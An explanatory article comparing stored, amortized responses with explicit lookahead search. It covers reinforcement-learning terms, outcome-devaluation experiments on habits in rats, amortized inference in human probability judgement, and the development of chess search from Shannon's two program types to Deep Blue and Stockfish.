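# Amortized policies and explicit search in brains and artificial agents

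## Stored responses, lookahead and habits

An agent, whether an animal or a computer program, can choose what to do in two broad ways. It can repeat a response it learned earlier for the situation, or it can work out where each available action would lead and take the one with the best result. Psychologists have long studied this contrast in animals that press levers for food, and computer scientists encounter it when they design programs that play games or steer robots. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) gives the everyday example of people who have moved house. They can plan a new route home from work, but while talking to a friend they may make the wrong turn towards their old address.

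### Basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward. Its standard description of a task lists the *states* an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and the reward in each state. A *policy* is a rule that maps a state to an action or to probabilities over actions. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the reward, or chance of winning, that follows from a state or an action. A *model* of the environment is the agent's own version of the task description, which it can use to predict the state an action will lead to and the reward there.

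The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, connects these pieces. For an agent that always takes its best option, and in the notation of Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, it reads:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, R(s′) is the reward there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later reward count for less. The maximum is over the next actions a′, and E is the average over the states that might follow. *Model-based* choice uses a model to predict consequences. The agent can compute the right-hand side at the moment of choice by predicting s′, then the states that could follow s′, and so on. *Model-free* choice uses values or policies learned directly from experience. For example, the agent can store Q(s, a) and correct it a little after each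 experience.

*Search* means generating several possible futures at decision time, evaluating them and choosing among them. *Lookahead* is broader and covers any use of predicted future states. A *plan* is an internally represented sequence of future actions that influences what the agent does. *Amortization* means doing the computation once, during learning, so that later answers come from a fast learned mapping.

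### What each way of choosing costs

Lookahead requires computation at every decision, and the amount rises steeply with the number of steps considered. With two options at each step, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences over ten steps and more than a million over twenty. If chance also affects what happens, each action has several possible results, which adds more branches to the search tree.

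*Value iteration*, one of the methods that Carvalho and colleagues describe, avoids tracing each path separately by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation to every state and reusing the results. One sweep still takes a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is about two million for 1,000 states and two actions, and nearly all of that work concerns states the agent is not in. Tree search starts only from the present state and follows some of the paths. Daw, Niv and Dayan point out in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that a common compromise is to search partway and use a stored value for the unexplored remainder. The game-playing program AlphaZero does this. Searching further is not always better, because no learned model is fully accurate and its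 errors add up with each simulated step.

An agent with stored values does not have to look ahead when it chooses, since it only looks up the action with the highest value. However, it needs many trials to make those values accurate, and it is slow to adapt when the world changes. A stored value is a single sum of all the reward that the agent expects from then on, with no record of which part came from which outcome. An agent that hears about a roadblock therefore cannot correct just the affected part, as Drummond and Niv explain. It has to run into the roadblock, possibly several times, to update the value. A model-based agent can change its policy without relearning, but it needs more time and resources than an agent that consults a table (Kool, 2018).

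### A choice between two turns

Suppose an animal in a maze can turn left, to food worth 8, or right, to food worth 6. It has learned both values and normally turns left. Then the left food becomes worthless, and the animal learns this outside the maze.

If the animal looks ahead, it predicts that a left turn leads to the spoiled food, counts that food as 0, compares 0 with 6 and turns right on its next visit.

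Suppose instead that it relies on stored values and corrects them by the usual rule:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − old value)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 0, each unrewarded left turn lowers the stored value of turning left by a tenth. The value falls from 8 to 7.2, then to 6.48, then to 5.83, so the animal switches after the third unrewarded turn, when the value is first below 6. At a learning rate of 0.5 it would switch after one, and at 0.01 after 29. But a high rate also makes the stored value drop sharply whenever a reward is missing by chance.

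An animal with a frozen policy, a bare rule to turn left that no longer changes with experience, never switches.

In the example, the animal that looks ahead switches at once only because it already knows that the food is worthless. If someone had spoiled the food in secret, it would also have turned left at least once. Errors in stored values are harder to notice when the neglected option improves. If the value of the food on the right rose to 10 while the left stayed at 8, an animal that always chose the higher stored value would keep turning left, because it would never visit the right side and discover the change. This is why reinforcement-learning programs occasionally try actions that seem inferior.

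### The outcome-devaluation test

Two schools of psychology once disagreed about whether real animals behave like the first or the second creature in the maze. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response but is not part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman held that animals learn which action brings about which outcome. The two views make opposite predictions about a rat that learns to press a lever for a food and then stops wanting that food.

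Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested this. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food and received another kind for free, regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in a second they alternated strictly within each session. The experimental group then acquired an aversion to the food they had earned, while the control group acquired an aversion to the free food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

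In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. The control group rules out the simplest alternative, that a rat with any fresh food aversion presses less, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The test also had to withhold food, because a rat that received the now-disgusting pellets could have learned on the spot to stop pressing, as the maze animal did after three disappointments. Without pellets, the rats had to combine what they already knew about what the lever produced with what they knew about how much that food was now worth.

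This procedure became known as *outcome devaluation*, and it provides working definitions of goal-directed actions and habits. A *goal-directed action* depends on knowing what the action brings about and currently wanting that outcome. A *habit* is an action that a cue triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. In later studies, the amount of practice often determined which kind of behavior rats showed. They pressed less for a devalued food after moderate training (for example, four daily sessions) but kept pressing after extensive training (for example, fifteen sessions). Extensively trained rats still pressed less for devalued food if they had lesions in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain. Moderately trained rats with lesions in the prelimbic cortex, part of the frontal lobe, were insensitive to devaluation.

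But practice does not always produce habits. Rats that could earn two different foods with two different actions stayed sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) trained rats on schedules that tie food to the number of presses, and goal-directed control appeared to grow with training (*Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*).

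An animal can also fail a devaluation test for reasons other than habit. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, a chain pull and a lever press, for a sugar solution. They then made the sugar aversive by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When tested without sugar, the rats performed the second action less but the first as often as a control group did. In a second experiment, some of the rats tasted the sugar again before the test. These rats performed the first action less too, so it had not become a habit. The rats apparently needed to experience how bad the sugar now tasted before its lower value could affect the first action. This requirement does not hold in every set-up, since Robert Rescorla had found devaluation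 effects without a second taste.

### Habits as model-free, planning as model-based

Daw and colleagues connected the two vocabularies in 2005 by proposing that habits come from a model-free system that stores, or *caches*, one number per action, and that goal-directed actions come from a model-based system that searches a tree of consequences. This explains the devaluation test. A cached value does not record which food the action produces, so an aversion to that food does not change the value until the animal presses the lever and gets the food again. A tree search includes the food among the consequences it evaluates, so its result changes as soon as the food's value does.

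Daw and colleagues also offered a reason for having both systems. In their simulations, each system estimated its own uncertainty, and the more certain one supplied the value of the action. Early in training this was the tree system, because every experience immediately improved its estimates for the whole task, while in the caching system information about a reward reached earlier actions only slowly. After long training, the caching system controlled the lever press, because the tree system had to search an extra step to get from the lever to the food and the simulation added noise at each step. With two actions and two foods, there was less experience with each, so the tree system remained the more certain one. The match with the rat data is good but qualitative, and it depends on the assumed noise. Daw and colleagues rated the evidence on actions close to the reward as less persuasive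 than the rest.

The re-tasting results are harder to explain. Balleine and colleagues attribute them to two motivational processes, one for actions near the reward and one for actions further away. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that a second taste makes the tree system's estimate of the food's value more certain, which lets that system take over from the cache. If so, animals with lesions that disable the caching system should not need the second taste.

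Some recent work still treats habits as stored responses and goal-directed behaviour as lookahead. In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built simulated people with a store of cue-and-action pairs for habits and a language model that predicts consequences for goal-directed behaviour. Not everyone accepts that habits contain stored values. In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025) use a model of human choice in which a habit is a tendency to repeat an action whatever its past results.

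### Three separate questions

In the two-system picture, a goal-directed choice is computed at the moment of decision, uses a model of consequences, and depends on what outcomes are worth now. A habit has none of these properties. But a system can have some of them without the others, and artificial systems often do.

An agent can use its model to update stored values before it has to choose. Lecture slides from McGill University (2022), based on Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple way to do this. The program picks a state and an action at random, draws a predicted reward and next state from its model, and updates the stored value as if the experience had been real. In the maze, an animal that had learned of the spoiled food could rehearse the left turn three times in its sleep, lower the turn's stored value to 5.83 and turn right on its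 next visit. It would pass a devaluation test without looking ahead at the junction.

An agent can also store predictions of where its actions lead without storing how valuable those places are. Carvalho and colleagues review this idea under the name *successor representation*, a table of how often each future state will follow from the present one. For the maze, the table would record that left leads to one food and right to the other. Multiplying these entries by the foods' current values, 0 and 6, gives the correct choice without a search. But if someone moved the walls so that the left turn led to a different place, the table would be out of date and the animal would have to relearn it.

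A policy could also receive the current worth of both foods as part of its input. After enough training in which the foods' worth varied, it could map "left 0, right 6" directly to a right turn. Such a policy is model-free and fully amortized, but its choices still depend on what the foods are worth now.

Conversely, an agent that searches carefully will seem to act from habit if the left food is still worth 8 in its model. The rats that had not tasted the sugar again may have been searching with an outdated model like this.

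Speed is an equally poor guide. Delamater, in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, reports on rats that practised a sequence of actions for either 20 or 60 days, long enough to study it as an automatic routine. When the reward was devalued, both groups remained equally goal-directed on an overall measure. A devaluation test is therefore evidence about whether behaviour follows the reward's current value, and only indirect evidence about the mechanism. To learn when the computation happens or whether it uses a model, an experimenter needs other evidence, such as how long the choice takes, how it changes when an action starts to lead somewhere new, or what the agent's internal activity represents before it acts.

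## How people reuse past inferences

Amortization applies to judging probabilities as well as choosing actions. When people judge how likely something is, such as a patient with a cough having pneumonia or a kitchen containing a toaster, they usually answer within seconds. According to the theory of *amortized inference*, they are this fast because they reuse earlier judgements instead of working out each new one from scratch. The theory also predicts particular errors, which psychologists have used to test it.

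### Why exact inference is costly

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after someone has seen data d:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) · P(h′)

P(h) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. It is often a known frequency, or *base rate*. P(d | h) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The result, P(h | d), is the *posterior*. The sum in the denominator includes every hypothesis h′ that could explain the data.

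The calculation is easy with two hypotheses. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 0.3, and the data are four times as probable if it is true as if it is false, a *likelihood ratio* of 4. The prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 1.71, or a probability of 0.63.

The denominator in Bayes' rule becomes hard to compute in larger problems. Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, considers someone who sees one object in a scene and wonders what else is there. If the scene holds 26 other objects and each could be any of 1,000 kinds, the denominator has 10⁷⁸ terms, which is on the scale of the number of atoms in the universe.

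Iterative methods avoid this sum. In *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, the reasoner starts from one hypothesis, considers a random change to it and compares the two. The reasoner always switches to a more probable hypothesis and sometimes switches to a less probable one. The comparison requires only the prior and likelihood of the two hypotheses, because the sum is the denominator of both posterior probabilities and cancels out. In the long run, the share of time the reasoner spends on each hypothesis equals that hypothesis's posterior probability.

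But every new question requires a new run, and earlier runs do not make it shorter. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, call such methods memoryless and argue that people cannot work this way. Their example is a blotchy picture of a dalmatian. Most people struggle to make out the dog the first time, but recognise it at once when they see the picture again.

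### One mapping for many problems

*Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) described algorithms that do much of the computation in advance. In the version now common in machine learning, the learner trains a single function, q(h | d; φ), that takes data d and returns a probability for each hypothesis h. All problems share the function's adjustable parameters φ, such as the weights of a neural network, whereas an iterative method would fit separate parameters to each problem. The trained network can then process new data without further fitting (*Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, 2016).

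Training looks for the parameters that make the function's answers as close as possible to the true posteriors, on average over the problems the learner meets:

φ* = argmin E[ KL( q(h | d; φ) ‖ P(h | d) ) ]

KL( q ‖ P ) = Σ q(h | d; φ) · log( q(h | d; φ) / P(h | d) )

E is the average over problems. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they become more different. The learner can find φ without being given the correct posteriors. Each posterior P(h | d) is the prior times the likelihood, divided by a denominator that does not depend on φ, so leaving out the denominator does not change the φ that the learner finds.

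Because the objective is an average, common problems count for more than rare ones. A function with unlimited capacity could still answer every problem correctly. One with limited capacity will be accurate on the problems it meets often and less accurate elsewhere. The error that comes from sharing one mapping is the *amortization gap*:

gap(d) = KL( q(h | d; φ*) ‖ P(h | d) ) − min KL( q(h) ‖ P(h | d) )

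The minimum is the smallest error that an answer of the same form could achieve if the learner fitted it to this one problem.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) describes a short, correct answer from a trained vision-language model as amortized inference, but notes that it uses the term as an analogy, not in the formal Bayesian sense.

### A mapping that underweights the prior

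Bayes' rule becomes an addition if each probability p is written as its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). In the example above, the prior's log-odds are −0.85 and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 1.39. Their sum is 0.54, which is again a probability of 0.63. A learned mapping may give the two terms other weights:

posterior log-odds = a · prior log-odds + b · log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule has a = b = 1. If a is 0.4 and b is 1, the sum is −0.34 + 1.39 = 1.05, and the mapping gives 0.74 instead of the correct 0.63. The error depends on the problem. With a prior of 0.5, the error is zero because the prior's log-odds are zero, so a has no effect. With a prior of 0.05, the mapping gives 0.55 instead of 0.17. A single number can express any posterior over two hypotheses, so all of this error is amortization gap.

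Noise and past problems can together explain the learner's weight of 0.4 on the prior. If the learner registered both inputs perfectly, any varied set of problems would teach it weights of 1 and 1. Suppose instead that it registers the prior's log-odds with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5, as a simple stand-in for limited capacity. The weight that minimizes its average squared error is then V / (V + 0.25), where V is the variance of the prior's log-odds across past problems. If half the priors were 0.4 and half 0.6, V is 0.16 and the weight is 0.4. If they were 0.1 and 0.9, V is 4.8 and the weight is 0.95. The learner in the example has therefore practised on problems in which the priors were close to even and the evidence usually determined the answer.

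### Answers that carry over to the next question

Gershman and Goodman looked for reuse between two related questions. They told 146 people about a general with two officers below him, one of whom had two subordinates. The general defects with probability 0.5, and everyone else defects with probability 0.7 if their superior does and 0.3 if not. The smaller question asked whether the officer with subordinates had defected, given what his subordinates did. The larger question asked whether the general had defected, given what the same two subordinates and the other officer did. Half of the participants answered the smaller question first, and the rest answered it later.

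Answering the small question helps answer the larger one. For instance, if everyone else has defected, Bayes' rule gives 0.84 for the middle officer and 0.80 for the general. Someone who put the middle officer at only 0.60 and built on that answer would put the general at 0.73. Gershman and Goodman made this kind of prediction for each participant. The correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.28 when the small question came first and −0.11, which is not distinguishable from zero, when it came later. There was no correlation in either order for a similar large question with no matching small question.

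In a second experiment, people answered as fast as they could, and those who had already answered the small question sped up more on the large one. These effects are small. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in answers, and the differences between the two orders barely reached statistical significance.

Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017), in *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, manipulated participants' earlier answers instead of relying on differences between people. Their 84 participants imagined a photograph that contained, say, a table, and estimated the probability that it also contained an object beginning with C. Some questions included typical examples (chair, computer, curtain), some included unlikely ones (cannon, cow, canoe), and the rest included none. The examples do not change the correct answer, but typical ones raised people's estimates and unlikely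 ones lowered them. Participants then estimated the probability of an object beginning with C or R, without examples. Those who had just read the unlikely examples still gave lower estimates, but the effect of the typical examples did not carry over.

In further experiments, published in 2018 and included in Dasgupta's thesis, the group tested whether people remember the individual objects they thought of during the first question or only the probability they arrived at. The researchers had 80 participants hold digits in memory during one of the two questions. People who are busy with digits think of fewer objects, so their answer depends more on the examples in the question. Holding digits during the first question should therefore increase the carry-over if people store only the answer, but reduce it if they store the objects, because they would have fewer biased objects to reuse.

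When the two questions overlapped, the carry-over was larger with digits during the first question (a standardized effect of 0.80) than during the second (0.56), which favours stored answers as the explanation. The support is moderate because one of the two wording effects behind the larger figure would narrowly miss significance on the usual two-sided test.

Reuse helps only if the old answer is relevant. In the last experiment, 100 people answered a question about a photograph containing one object, such as a rug, and then the same question about a photograph containing a similar object, such as a curtain, or a dissimilar one, such as a car. After typical examples, carry-over was detectable when the objects were similar but not when they were dissimilar. But the difference between the two cases was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), so it is uncertain how selective people are.

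### Learning which information to ignore

In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) extend the idea from pairs of questions to a long history of problems, and use it to explain two errors that seem to contradict each other. *Conservatism* here means under-reaction to evidence (*b* < 1). Ward Edwards and his students found it when people had to judge from a sample of poker chips whether a bag held mostly red or mostly blue ones. *Base-rate neglect* is under-reaction to the prior (*a* < 1).

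Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed base-rate neglect with a description of a man named Jack. They told one group that he came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another that he came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Whatever the description suggests about his job, the odds that he is an engineer should differ between the groups by a factor of 5.4. The groups' average probability estimates were 0.50 and 0.55, so their odds differed by a factor of only 1.2. *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* notes that psychologists have often read conservatism as flawed Bayesian reasoning, and base-rate neglect as a sign that people do not reason in a Bayesian way at all.

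Dasgupta and colleagues trained a small neural network on the problems from 15 published experiments. The network takes the prior, the likelihoods and the data as input and returns a posterior. With two units in its middle layer, it under-reacted to evidence as people do, most of all when samples were large or the evidence was very informative. A network this small gives nearly the same answer to all extreme problems, whether the correct probability is 0.993 or much closer to 1. It also gave too little weight to priors. With eight units, both errors almost disappeared.

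They then tested whether practice changes the weights that people use. On each trial, 201 participants saw a wheel of fortune that selects one of two urns, saw a ball drawn from the selected urn, and judged which urn the ball came from. For one group, the wheel strongly favoured one urn (probabilities of 0.7 to 0.9) while the urns had similar contents. For the other group, the wheel was nearly even and the urns differed clearly. After 80 such trials, both groups worked on the same kinds of test problem. The table gives the weights that best fit the test answers of the participants and of networks with the same training.

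| Practice problems | People: prior (a) | People: evidence (b) | Network: prior (a) | Network: evidence (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative wheel, similar urns | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Nearly even wheel, distinct urns | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

For the invented problem with a prior of 0.3 and a likelihood ratio of 4, the first group's weights imply an answer of 0.56 and the second group's imply 0.65. Practice therefore shifted people's weights in the predicted direction, but far less than it shifted the networks' weights. One likely reason is that people had years of experience with other problems, while the networks were trained only on the experiment.

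The theory also predicts that learners will neglect an informative prior that never changes, because they cannot learn how much it matters. In a well-known problem, 85% of a city's taxis are Blue and the rest are Green. A witness who is right 8 times out of 10 says that the taxi in an accident was Green. The probability that it was Green is 0.41, but in studies that give each person only one base rate, many people largely ignore it. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues found that people used base rates more when each person saw two different ones. Dasgupta reports the same difference in the network.

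People's judgements also depend on whether a problem's content is believable. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) treats this belief bias as further evidence for amortization, because a mapping with limited capacity has to specialize in the combinations of probabilities it often receives.

### Few samples, simple rules and forgetting

Sampling can explain some of these errors without any reuse. Suppose a person runs a short Markov chain that begins with the examples in the question. If the chain begins at "chair", most alternatives are less probable in a room with a table, so the chain tends to stay there and the person keeps counting an object beginning with C. If it begins at "canoe", it soon moves to a more likely object, such as a toothbrush, and the person underestimates the objects beginning with C. This explains how wording affects a single answer, but if each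 question starts a new chain, the wording of one question cannot affect the answer to the next.

A sampler could produce carry-over by starting the second chain where the first stopped, but this would not save any work. Dasgupta's participants, however, remembered the digits better when the second question overlapped with the first, which suggests they had more capacity to spare.

Explanations based on simple rules of thumb, or *heuristics*, have similar problems. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge a hypothesis by how closely the evidence resembles a typical case. This explains base-rate neglect but not conservatism. Another proposal is that people stay close to the last number they gave. If so, the carry-over shouldn't depend on whether two questions overlap, but it was stronger when they did. People might switch between heuristics to suit the situation, but most theories of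 how they choose one require feedback, which people never get for many everyday judgements.

In another account, precise beliefs take considerable cognitive resources to maintain, so the model in *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* gradually discards past observations. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating and real-world beliefs*, Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022) studied a related effect with sequences of coloured beads. If people underweight what they believed before each new bead, their final belief should depend on the order of the beads.

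Both accounts concern evidence within one problem. To separate them from amortization, an experimenter has to vary earlier, independent problems and keep the test problem the same, as the urn study did. But the urn result also fits a simpler explanation, that practice teaches people whether to look at the wheel or the urns. The carry-over between questions about photographs is harder to explain that way.

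Reuse is also unlikely to account for every error. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* concludes that conservatism has a different source from some other common mistakes, such as treating independent causes as related. It bases this on the effects of time pressure and on how confident people were.

### Starting from a fast guess

Reuse and step-by-step inference can also work together. *Predictive coding* is a theory in which the brain repeatedly adjusts its beliefs until they predict incoming signals well. *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions* describes a hybrid version in which a learned mapping supplies a belief that earlier rounds of adjustment reached under similar conditions, and the new round starts from there. The article suggests that this could help explain delusions that arise suddenly and resist revision. The results of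 the slower, step-by-step process can also train the fast mapping, as they do in AlphaZero.

Dasgupta suggests that a learned mapping could propose hypotheses to a sampler. In the invented problem, the mapping's answer was 0.74, so about three in four proposals will be "true". The sampler then weights each proposal by its prior times its likelihood, divided by the probability that the mapping gave it. With relative likelihoods of 4 and 1, a "true" proposal gets a weight of 0.3 × 4 / 0.74 = 1.62 and a "false" one gets 0.7 × 1 / 0.26 = 2.69. Three "true" proposals and one "false" one give an estimate of 4.86 / (4.86 + 2.69) = 0.64, close to the correct 0.63.

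If people work this way, past problems should influence their quick answers most, and this influence should fade as they think for longer. But it would fade slowly for a hypothesis to which the mapping assigns a probability near zero, because the sampler would rarely draw it.

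## Search and knowledge in chess programs

Chess programs also combine a slow search through possible moves with a fast *evaluation function*, a formula or neural network that estimates how good a position is without looking ahead. Programmers have argued since 1950 about how much of each a program needs. Because programs can play thousands of games against each other, researchers can measure how much a program improves with more search or more knowledge.

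### Minimax

A program could in principle play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, calculated that this would take far too long. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move and its reply give about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives 10¹²⁰. At one line per microsecond, choosing the first move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years. A program could also play without searching, by looking up the right move for every position in a dictionary. This would be a fully amortized policy, but the dictionary would need about 10⁴³ entries.

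A practical program therefore stops searching early and estimates the value of the positions it has reached. Shannon's example evaluation function counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The score is White's total minus Black's.

*Minimax* search applies this function only to the positions at the end of the search and then works backwards. With values measured from White's point of view, each earlier position takes the highest value among the positions that can follow it if it is White's turn, and the lowest if it is Black's. The method resembles the Bellman equation, with the opponent's best reply in place of an average over chance events.

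Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest values below come from Shannon's example, and the others are invented.

| White's move | Values after Black's replies | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 6 | 1 |
| B | −7, 8, 2 | −7 |
| C | 5, −6, 9 | −6 |

White should play A. Moves B and C could lead to an 8 or a 9, but only if Black replies badly.

### Shannon's two types of program

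Shannon called a program *type A* if it follows every line to the same fixed depth. He estimated that looking three moves ahead for each side, or six *plies* (a ply is one move by one player), would take about 10⁹ evaluations. Even at one microsecond per evaluation, which he considered very optimistic, the program would need more than 16 minutes per move.

He also expected it to play badly, because it stops at the same depth whatever is happening on the board. If the search ends just after a queen captures a queen, the program counts one side as a queen ahead, although the other side is about to recapture.

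A *type B* program searches only promising lines, but searches them more deeply. Shannon proposed two additional functions for this. One checks whether a position is quiet enough to evaluate. The program follows each line until it reaches such a position, searching at least two moves and at most about ten. The other function rates how much each move deserves attention, giving high scores to checks, captures and attacks. The required score rises with depth, so the program might consider all of its own first moves but only the more forceful replies.

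Shannon preferred type B partly because strong human players examine few lines and carry them to a sensible stopping point. Forceful moves also take little computation to follow, since they leave the opponent few replies. Even a moderate filter that keeps 10 of 30 moves per position reduces the final positions in a six-ply search from 729 million to one million. But Shannon warned that the filter must not remove moves that only look bad, such as placing a piece where the opponent can capture it, because these are often very strong.

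### How alpha-beta pruning saves work

*Alpha-beta pruning* skips much of the tree without any risk of changing the minimax value. In the example above, it works as follows:

1. The program evaluates all three replies to A and finds that A is worth 1.
2. It evaluates the first reply to B and gets −7. Black can choose this reply, so B is worth at most −7, whatever the other two replies lead to. The program skips them.
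3. The first reply to C gives 5, which settles nothing. The second gives −6, so C is also worse than A, and the program skips the third.

The program has evaluated six positions instead of nine and still chooses A. In such cases, it does not always find the exact value of every move, but it does establish that no rejected move is better than A.

In deeper trees, the same reasoning also works for the other player. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives an example in which Black already has a reply that holds White to 5. White's first continuation after a different reply is worth 6. Black would avoid that reply, so the program does not need to examine White's other continuations there. The program tracks *alpha*, the value White can already secure, and *beta*, the value to which Black can already hold White. It abandons a position as soon as one player has a better option elsewhere.

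How much this saves depends on the order of the moves. If the program examined B first, then C, then A, each move would be better than the last and it would have to evaluate all nine positions. If it examined A first and always began with Black's strongest reply, five would be enough. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that, with W moves in every position and a depth of D plies, the smallest possible number of final positions is:

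W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

The brackets round D/2 up and down. With 30 moves and six plies, the result is 30³ + 30³ − 1 = 53,999 positions, compared with 729 million for the full tree. At Shannon's speed, the search would take about a twentieth of a second instead of 12 minutes. The exponent is halved because, to prove that a move is good, the program must consider all the opponent's replies but needs only one good answer to each.

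Perfect ordering would require knowing the best moves in advance, so programs estimate which moves are likely to be best. They try captures early, and they search to a shallow depth first, then start the next, deeper search with the best move found. They also store positions and their results in a *transposition table*, so they can reuse a result when a different order of moves leads to the same position.

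Game-playing programs are good at guessing which move to try first. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, tested strong programs for chess, checkers and Othello. At positions where the program could stop early, the first move it tried was enough to justify stopping over 90% of the time where it had searched deeply, and about 90% of the time near the end of the search (75% for the Othello program). In published figures for four chess programs, the searches were 1.2 to 2.2 times as large as the usual estimate of the minimum. Plaat and colleagues showed that the true minimum is lower, because a different move can sometimes justify stopping after less work.

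Alpha-beta therefore also relies on fast judgements about which moves are promising. But a wrong guess only slows alpha-beta down, whereas it can make a type B program discard the best move.

### Why type A won for decades

Early programs included both types. UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describe a type A program at Los Alamos that searched four plies in 12 minutes on a reduced 6 × 6 board. A type B program on an IBM 704 searched four plies of full chess in 8 minutes and played like a passable amateur. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was more popular until the 1970s.

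The weakness of selective search was that the filter's errors accumulate with depth. If a filter keeps the best move 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it keeps all six moves of a six-ply line is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. David Slate and Larry Atkin, whose Chess 4.x programs considered every move, regarded the loss of a key move early in the tree as the main design problem of selective search. Marsland still advised against most such filters in 1986.

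Type A programs also benefited from faster computers. With good move ordering, each extra ply multiplies the work by about √30, or 5.5. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) reports that a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent scores roughly 80% of the points. That is a lead of about 240 points on the *Elo* scale, which rates players from their results against each other. A computer 5.5 times as fast could provide that lead without any new chess knowledge. Marsland and Björnsson explain that even programs with elementary knowledge played reasonably well with enough search, which led some teams to build special hardware. At the 1980 computer world championship, one such machine, Belle, tied with Chaos, one of the few remaining selective programs, and then won the playoff convincingly.

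The type A programs that won had nevertheless adopted part of Shannon's type B strategy. Searching to a fixed depth causes the *horizon effect*, in which a program makes pointless delaying moves because they push a loss beyond the last ply. In Marsland's example, Black cannot save the queen but can block the attacking bishop with one pawn after another. A program searching eight plies ahead might give up four pawns and still rate the queen as safe. Programs reduce the problem with *quiescence search*, which follows captures and other forcing moves beyond the depth limit until the position is quiet.

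### Deep Blue and the return of selective search

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is often cited as a triumph of brute-force search. It had 480 special-purpose chess chips. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the machine could examine all lines to an average depth of about 12 plies in three minutes.

Deep Blue's designers wanted a highly uneven search. Their earlier machine, Deep Thought, had lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who clearly searched much deeper than the machine. Deep Blue therefore searched every line to a minimum depth, to guard against simple errors, and used *extensions* to search further along lines in which one side's threats left the other with hardly any choice. Each pair of a forcing move and a forced reply added credit to a line, and Deep Blue searched the line more deeply once it had enough credit.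 Extending every such line in full would have made the search practically endless. The extensions typically reduced the depth to which Deep Blue could search all lines by two plies.

Knowledge also mattered. The 1996 version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2. Its designers judged its search acceptable and spent most of the following year on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. The new version won 3.5–2.5. However, the team also more than doubled the number of chips, and each match had only six games, so the two results cannot show how much the added knowledge contributed.

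Later programs became more selective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the methods in Stockfish, an open-source engine that won a major computer championship in 2016. In addition to extensions, Stockfish uses *reductions*, searching unpromising moves less deeply. Usually, if a move does better than expected in the shallow search, the program searches it again at full depth. Misjudging a move at first therefore does less harm than in the early type B programs, which discarded the move outright.

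*Null-move pruning* tests a position by letting one side pass. If White can pass and still score above beta, a real move should do at least as well, so the program stops searching the position. The test takes little computation because the program searches less deeply after the pass. It can fail in *zugzwang*, where every legal move makes things worse and passing would be best, so programs use simple rules to avoid the test in such positions. Deep Blue's designers knew of null-move pruning but did not think the early research justified building it into their hardware.

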